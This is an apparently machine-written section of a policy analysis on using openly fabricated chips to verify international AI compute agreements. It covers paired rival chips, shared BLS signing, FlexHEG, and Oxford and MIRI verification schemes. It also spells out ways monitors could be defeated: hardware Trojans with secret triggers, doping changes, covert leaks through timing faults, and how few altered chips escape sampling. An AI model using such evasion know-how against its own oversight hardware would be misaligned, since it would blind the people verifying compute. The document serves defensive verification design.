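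Inspectors would gain a reference that neither foundry controls alone. They could compare dies from Minnesota and Shanghai layer by layer and ask about every difference that fill or optical correction doesn't explain. This would help most with implants, because the other foundry's die would show what doping pattern to expect. A Trojan would escape detection only if both foundries had added the same one, or if it were smaller than the normal differences between the foundries.

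### IHP and X-FAB divide a process

Two foundries can also each make part of the same wafer. For some IHP chips, IHP builds the transistors and X-FAB, a commercial foundry group based in Belgium, supplies the wiring technology. X-FAB (2021) announced that it would join IHP's transistors to the copper wiring of its own 130-nanometre process. Customers can now choose this wiring for SG13G2, and Europractice's *Prototyping & Fabrication Services* lists a faster process, SG13G3Cu, with eight wiring layers from X-FAB.

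Security researchers have long proposed dividing manufacture this way so that the foundry making the transistors never sees the wiring and can't tell what the circuit does. Dividing the work wouldn't hide what a verification chip does, because its whole layout is public, but it would still limit what each foundry could do alone. The foundry making the transistors couldn't connect the signing key to an output with a strip of metal on an upper layer, and the one making the wiring couldn't swap a cell or change an implant.

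Splitting production between two foundries would also make inspection easier. When the wafers pass from one foundry to the other, nothing covers the transistors yet except perhaps the lowest wiring, so inspectors could take a wafer and photograph the transistors from the front without grinding anything away. For a treaty, the obvious arrangement is for one side to make the transistors and the other the wiring, with an inspection in between. No pair of rival states has tried this, and it would be difficult because the two foundries would have to agree on wafer size, alignment marks and contamination limits, and each could blame the other for faulty chips.

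X-FAB has since licensed IHP's fast bipolar transistors for its own platform. X-FAB quotes one of the partners calling this a "technology transfer", and Yole Group names X-FAB's factory near Paris as the site for volume production. According to Yazici's roadmap, one purpose of IHP's 130-nanometre technologies is transfer to commercial factories. IHP may therefore be more willing than most foundries to share a recipe with a second factory that both governments accept. IHP's *Process Specifications* already cover the main processing sequence and the electrical limits that a wafer must meet, so the second factory would at least know what it had to achieve. IHP would still need to supply the recipe, and the German government would have to allow it.

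### Running two chips side by side

If one government hosts the data centre and its rival wants reports from it, neither will trust a chip that only the other has made. They can install one chip made by each, send both the same measurements, and release a report only when the two chips agree.

If a report is released only when the host's chip and the rival's chip produce the same bits, a false report would need both chips to produce it, and the rival has no reason to build a chip that falsifies reports for the host. The rule also protects the host, because if the rival's chip alters a few bits of the report to leak secrets, the outputs won't match and the report won't be released. The check compares only outputs, so it works for ported chips as well as for copies made on the same process.

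Comparison during service also catches Trojans that testing would miss. For example, a chip might approve a false measurement only after it receives a secret 64-bit number. A billion tests with random numbers would have about one chance in 18 billion of finding the trigger. But the host has to send the number to the chip to cheat, and the rival's chip receives it too. The rival's chip works normally, so the two outputs differ.

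The chips don't need to run at the same speed, because they can exchange finished reports instead of matching every clock cycle. The designers of a ported chip therefore don't have to reproduce the original's memory delays. Each chip should compare the reports itself, because a separate comparing device would be one more thing for both governments to inspect.

### What comparison cannot catch

A chip can produce every output correctly while leaking a secret through its power consumption, faint radio signals or the timing of its answers. The host can defend itself by shielding the rival's chip, smoothing its power supply and releasing reports only at fixed times. The rival has a harder problem because its chip sits in the host's building. The host could measure the chip's power consumption at leisure to recover the signing key, and the outputs would still match.

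Both chips come from the same RTL, so an RTL error will produce the same wrong output in both. So will an error in shared firmware or a compromised synthesis tool that both governments used. The governments could reduce this risk by having separate teams write the RTL from one specification and comparing only the finished reports, but they would then have two designs to review, and both teams could misread an ambiguous specification in the same way. Even if both chips work perfectly, they will output the same false measurement if the host tampers with the sensor or cable that feeds them.

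Some mismatches will have innocent causes. SRAM contains random values when it powers up, so two chips can disagree until the firmware has cleared it, and a stray particle can flip a bit in either chip. The governments need to agree in advance how to handle a mismatch. A sensible rule would be to repeat the calculation on both chips from the saved input, accept the result if they now agree, and keep a record. If mismatches become frequent, the chips need to be replaced and opened for inspection, because a state could hide a test of its Trojan among frequent false alarms.

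### Random numbers and keys

Random numbers are supposed to differ between chips, so nobody can check them by comparison. The chips can combine them instead:

1. Each chip generates a random number and sends the other a hash of it, which fixes the number without revealing it.
2. Once both hashes have arrived, each chip reveals its number and checks the other's against the hash.
3. Both chips combine the two numbers with XOR, bit by bit, and use the result.

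The result is unpredictable as long as one chip's number is, even if the other chip's generator is rigged. Without the hashes, a rigged chip that received its partner's number first could set its own to produce any result. It can still withhold its number after computing the result, so the governments should treat repeated withholding as tampering.

A similar method works for the signing key. *A Touch of Evil* (2017) proposes an architecture named Myst, which spreads a key and the operations that use it across several untrusted chips from separate supply chains. The system stays secure "as long as at least one of them is not compromised", even if nobody can tell which one. It also tolerates every chip being compromised, provided that the attackers don't work together. Most commercial buyers would struggle to be sure of that, but the governments of the United States and China are unlikely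 to collude to compromise a system they both rely on.

BLS signatures, a standard scheme, show how two chips could share a key. The host's chip picks a secret number a and the rival's chip picks b. They publish gᵃ and gᵇ, where g is a fixed public value in a group in which working back from gᵃ to a is infeasible. Anyone can multiply the two to get the joint public key, gᵃ⁺ᵇ. To sign a report m, each chip raises a hash of the report, H(m), to the power of its own secret, and the product is the signature:

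H(m)ᵃ × H(m)ᵇ = H(m)ᵃ⁺ᵇ

Neither chip holds a + b, so neither can sign alone. Each contributes its half of the signature only if the report matches the one it calculated, so the comparison is part of signing. During key setup, each chip must also prove that it holds its own secret. Otherwise a compromised chip could publish a value that cancels out its partner's.

BLS also suits this use because each report has exactly one valid signature under a given key. In many other schemes the signer makes a random choice every time, and the rival's chip could use those choices to leak a few secret bits with each report. With BLS the host can check the rival's half against gᵇ and know that it contains nothing extra. But a large quantum computer would break BLS, so a long-lived agreement would eventually need a replacement with the same property.

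Shared signing makes extracting a key less rewarding, because the host would need both a and b to forge a report. The host could still try, and if it recovered both, it could sign anything. Shared signing also means that one broken chip stops the reports, so the governments could install several chips from each side and require a signature from at least one chip from each side.

Separate factories don't guarantee separate supply chains. The two foundries may order masks from the same company, and both governments may have used the same random number generator design or cell library. If one foundry copies the other's process, the overlap grows, because both chips then share a layout and a manufacturing recipe. Chips whose design was ported to each foundry's own process are therefore safer to run side by side, though chips made from the same layout are easier to inspect.

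## Deciding how much an agreement can rest on such a chip

Open fabrication gives a rival state strong evidence about some properties of a verification chip and almost none about others. Whether that is enough depends on what the chip has to do, and designers of verification schemes disagree about how much it should do. Some build a whole scheme around hardware that both sides trust, while others try to do without such hardware.

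### FlexHEG: a trusted processor beside every AI chip

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed the most demanding design, FlexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor that monitors all the data going in and out. This guarantee processor would check the chip's work against agreed rules, sign the result and, if the governments wanted, block forbidden work. It would accept new rules only with signatures from an agreed number of parties. The whole design was meant to be open source and able to resist tampering by a state. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible but unsure how secure and verifiable it could be.

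*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a fuller report for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, adds that every party must be satisfied with the monitoring of the supply chain. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests several ways to build trust in the processor. Governments could publish the design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They could use an FPGA, a chip that the user configures after manufacture, because its regular structure may be easier to inspect. Or they could buy processors from several manufacturers and have the processors vote, although this may make it easier for one bad processor to sabotage the AI chip.

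An open kit suits the first of these methods well because it provides a reference to compare the scans against. But the processor that Petrie and Aarne have in mind is far beyond what a 130-nanometre process can produce. They would like it to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which would take more than ten trillion operations a second. Basilisk, the Linux-capable processor from ETH Zurich, reaches about 100 megahertz, which is roughly 100,000 times too slow. A chip made with today's open kits could hold FlexHEG's keys, check the signatures on new rules or sign power readings, but it could not inspect an AI chip's traffic.

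An open kit does nothing to secure the enclosure. If the governments only want to verify past use, the enclosure just has to reveal any tampering. If they want guarantees about future use, it has to disable the AI chip before an intruder can get in. Petrie and Aarne found only four products with the highest American security rating for such enclosures. Nobody has publicly broken them, but it is unclear how well they would resist a state.

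Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also plan the oversight of production. Inspectors from each bloc would watch the factory, separate facilities would test every processor, and a random sample of perhaps one device in 1,000 would undergo much closer testing. At that rate, the sample has a 63 percent chance of including at least one altered device if an attacker slips in 1,000 of them, 95 percent if there are 3,000, and only 0.1 percent if there is one. Aarne and Petrie accept that one compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model from the system. They rely on the other layers of oversight to prevent that, and those layers depend much more on guards and procedures than on the chip's openness.

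### Oxford's narrow-purpose hardware

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the new hardware a smaller role. In one of its schemes, devices in the data centre's network record a hash of all the traffic that passes through them. The host later takes a sample of the original data to a neutral data centre that both governments built and oversee. Software there confirms that the sample matches the hashes, checks it against the rules and releases only the verdict.

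These devices don't need an advanced process, so Harack and colleagues suggest that governments could make them together in an older factory. They think design and installation might take as little as several months, although a full system for regulating data centres would take a few years of serious work. The open kits could help with cooperative production, but probably not with the network device. Petrie and Aarne note that a modern network card handles up to 800 gigabits a second, far more than the open kits' slow connections can carry. An open chip could sign hashes computed by a faster device, but the parties would then have to trust the faster device.

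Harack and colleagues are also wary of relying on inspection after manufacture, because nobody knows how to prove that two chips are identical. They think random inspection is useful if a cheat has to alter many devices, but useless if altering one is enough to compromise the whole system. They call for research into how complex a chip can be before inspection stops working. The tests on 28- to 90-nanometre chips, in which inspectors found most of the altered cells, are part of the answer.

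### The case against mutually trusted chips

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, starts from a stricter rule. A government should distrust any chip that it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it. Cankaya gives several reasons:

- The attackers are the most capable states in the world, and researchers have shown that a Trojan can consist of nothing but a change in doping.
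- A sound processor still depends on other parts. A device that reads an optical fibre, for example, needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn light into bits.
- Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with "extremely minimal" single-purpose chips. A review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

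Cankaya therefore designs a system in which each side trusts only its own chips. The rival's devices sit in the host's data centre and send out only hashes of the network traffic. A glass splitter copies each outgoing signal to the host, which computes the same hashes to check that nothing else is leaving. The host's equipment then retransmits the signal, which removes anything hidden in the timing or colour of the light, and another splitter lets the rival confirm that the host has not altered the message.

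The rival later picks hashes at random. The host has to supply the matching data to a sealed room, where each side's computer repeats the original work. A verdict leaves the room only if the two computers agree. Both governments have to inspect the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures, but these contain no logic that could hide a Trojan.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) extends the hashing to every wire that carries information in or out of a cluster. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes testing how well a permitted computation predicts the data that leaves. Better prediction leaves less room to smuggle out the results of forbidden work.

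### What supporters of open fabrication can reply

Cankaya argues mainly against the idea that two rivals could both trust a general-purpose processor or AI chip. A chip that signs meter readings is instead close to the minimal chips that Cankaya concedes are possible, provided designers keep it small. HEP's first security module has a processor and 10 square millimetres of memory, so it is hard to call minimal. Replacing its firmware with fixed logic would remove most of the memory, which is the part of the chip that inspectors have the least experience checking.

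The nuclear record is also weaker evidence than it looks, since most of it predates open kits, and a public layout makes inspection much easier. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, from Flashbots, a cryptocurrency research company that wants trustworthy security chips for its own purposes, calls a verifiable supply chain "within reach". But even with a public layout, inspectors can only reduce the doping risk, not remove it.

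A better reply uses Cankaya's own reasoning about deterrence. For the rest of the system, Cankaya doesn't demand proof that cheating is impossible. It is enough that the chance of detection, multiplied by the cost of discovery, exceeds the expected gain. If p is the chance of detection, C the cost of discovery and G the value of undetected cheating, a rational government will not cheat when

p × C > (1 − p) × G

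Inspectors who open 30 dies from a batch of 1,000 have about a 94 percent chance of catching a cheat that needs 100 altered chips, even if they miss one in ten of the altered dies they open. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the gain from success is at least about 16 times the loss from discovery. If the cheat needs only one altered chip, opening 80 dies gives a 7 percent chance of catching it, and cheating is worthwhile even if the gain is a tenth of the loss. Open chips can therefore meet Cankaya's standard for some uses and fall far short of it for others.

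Cankaya could answer that a state can rehearse an attack on copies until it works, and can deny a technical anomaly. Rehearsal is a real danger, especially when the design is public. An anomaly in the chip is harder to deny than one in most of the system, because a stray particle may cause a failed hash, but an extra wire on a mask doesn't get there by accident. The host could still blame the foundry or accuse the rival of bribing someone there.

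The two approaches can also work together. Even in Cankaya's system, some devices must compare bits or confirm that both governments have signed a program before it runs, and Cankaya considers these tasks simple enough for very small hardware. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya adds that a tap's logic can be simple enough to inspect physically. A rival that made these devices with an open kit would give the host a better reason to let them into the building. The main drawback is time, because Cankaya wants equipment that governments can deploy within weeks or months, and a single open shuttle run takes about five months at best.

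### Assurance in tiers

No government can run the strongest checks on every chip. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that laboratories usually reserve them for small samples, high-risk batches and suspect parts. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available countermeasures from design to manufacture and concludes that none provides enough protection on its own. It recommends several layers of defence, with the most assurance for the chips whose compromise would do the most harm.

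The American government is moving in a similar direction with custom chips for defence. According to Rambus, which sells security technology for chips, new guidance on "Level of Assurance 1" is the first of three planned reports.

Dorschel and colleagues recommend an order of priorities for sensitive designs that is a good start for verification chips. A signed layout, a log of changes and strict control over file access come first, for every chip. Routine electrical tests and the ban on look-alike cells come next because they are cheap, and then inspectors open some dies. They can save dopant-sensitive imaging for chips where the stakes justify the expense.

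Tiers based on the attacker are less useful here, because a treaty chip always faces a state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places states in the top tier and lists a backdoor that spreads through a whole production run as their most serious attack. An open layout makes this one of the easier attacks to find, because the backdoor is in every die that inspectors open. A state that knows this will alter only a few chips, so the governments should set the tier by how much damage those few could do.

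Ilhan and colleagues also propose that neutral third parties carry out the verification. These would mostly help states without their own laboratories. The United States and China would probably still want to open the chips themselves, and an outside body would be more useful to them for keeping the sealed reserve of dies and settling disputes.

### One small chip, claim by claim

Suppose two governments agree to limit the computing in a data centre and use electricity as a rough measure of it. Petrie and Aarne consider power readings hard to falsify without physical changes. Each rack has a meter, and a small open chip beside it averages the readings over a minute, adds a counter and signs the result. The averaging protects the host. Harack and colleagues point out that readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from an AI model, and averaged readings do not carry the same danger.

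The governments order 1,000 chips from a foundry in a third country, using a kit with full cell layouts. Before the rival can believe a report, it has to accept seven claims:

| Claim | Evidence from the open path | What the rival still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The source code averages and signs correctly | Both governments' reviews, tests and proofs | Reviewers have missed no subtle flaw |
| The layout matches the code | Independent rebuilds and equivalence proofs | The tools share no fault, and the memory works as described |
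| The dies match the layout | Photographs of random dies, and hashes of the mask files | The unopened dies are like the opened ones, and nobody has changed the doping |
| The chip in the rack came from that batch | Infrared photographs from before and after installation | Seals and cameras would expose a swap for a close copy |
| Nobody else has the signing key | A public circuit that creates the key on the chip and never outputs it | The key is unpredictable, and the host has not extracted it |
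| The meter reading is true | None | Nobody has altered the meter or run a cable around it |
| The power figure reflects the amount of computing | None | The agreed conversion is roughly right |

The evidence is strongest for the claims at the top of the table, where both governments can repeat each other's work on public files. It gets weaker once the chip is in the host's building, and the last two claims don't depend on how the chip was made.

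If the rival were 95 percent sure of each claim, and its doubts were independent, it would be only 70 percent sure of the report. Opening enough dies to make it 99.9 percent sure of the claim that inspection tests would raise the total to only 73 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a government shouldn't spend its whole budget on inspecting dies. Once inspection is reasonably good, a second meter where the power enters the building would probably add more confidence than further inspection.

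The host's worries are different and easier to settle. It can see every message the chip sends, calculate the same averages from its own meter and insist on a signature method that cannot carry hidden data. The chip has no connection to the AI hardware, so it cannot shut anything down. The host would lose that protection if the governments later gave the chip FlexHEG's power to block forbidden work.

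Both governments also have to plan for honest mistakes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that engineers typically cannot fix a flaw in hardware after manufacture. Firmware is easier to correct, but both sides have to check every update. For a chip this simple, fixed logic and a budget for replacing the whole batch would be safer than updatable firmware.

### Giving the chip a different job

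A chip that is adequate for one job can be too risky for another, even if it comes from the same foundry and passes the same inspection. The last column of this table shows how many dies inspectors would have to open from a batch of 1,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding an altered one, assuming they never misread a photograph.

| The chip's job | What serious cheating requires | Dies to open |
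|---|---|---|
| Signing the power readings of one rack | About 100 altered chips, to hide a tenth of the computing | 29 |
| The same, if hiding 1 percent of the computing matters | 10 altered chips | 258 |
| Holding a secret that unlocks the whole system | 1 altered chip | 950 |
| Repeating a calculation that others can check | False answers do not survive a recheck | A few, to look for leaks |
| Computing an answer that the rival's chip also computes | Altered chips from both sides | A few, to look for leaks |

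**Holding secrets** is the task an open chip is least suited to. Opening 950 dies would leave 50 to use, and a physical attack in the host's building could still extract secrets from those. A chip that leaks a key still gives correct answers, so the leak may go unnoticed.

However, the damage depends on which secret is stolen. If every chip has its own key, a thief who extracts one can forge the reports of a single rack, about a thousandth of the total. If all the chips share one key, the same theft lets the host forge every report. Leaked model weights are worse still, because a single leak gives away the whole model and nobody can undo it.

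In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) similarly considers confidential computing, the security features already built into some AI chips, probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because its makers did not design it to withstand a great power. An open chip would have a more trustworthy origin, but that doesn't make it harder to attack once the host has it. Governments should keep anything as valuable as a frontier model off such a chip.

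**Repeating a calculation** is the easiest job if the party that distrusts the chip also has the input. In Cankaya's system, for example, the host has all the traffic and can recompute every hash. Similarly, anyone with the public keys can check the signatures on a new set of rules. In such cases, the chip's origin hardly affects whether the answer is right.

The chip can still leak information through deliberately timed faults. Cankaya wants the governments to agree on a limit for such faults. If the chip reports once a day and the limit is five faults a year, the timing of the faults can encode at most about 36 bits, far short of a typical 256-bit key. If it reports every minute, the same five faults could encode about 88 bits. The governments should therefore count faults over the chip's whole life and replace it before the total becomes dangerous.

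**Computing alongside a rival's chip** extends this protection to private inputs, because each government relies on the chip it made and a mismatch between the two chips stops the report. Aarne and Petrie consider this arrangement for two blocs, which would still need an enclosure they both trust to protect the comparison. They suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's, and acknowledge that duplication might raise the cost of security from 5 to 10 percent of the hardware cost. Cankaya's glass splitters are a cheaper way to let each side see the other's output, but they need guards and cameras around them. Harack and colleagues suggest adding a third device from a party both sides find credible, so that all three can raise an alarm if their hashes differ.

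For the United States and China, which both have foundries, this is the safest way to use verification chips, and it makes open fabrication helpful but not essential. Most other countries cannot make their own chips. Aarne and Petrie think these countries could rely on the paired chips as long as the two blocs don't collude. A country that doubts this can still check an open chip for itself by taking part in the random draw and photographing the dies in its own laboratory or a university's.
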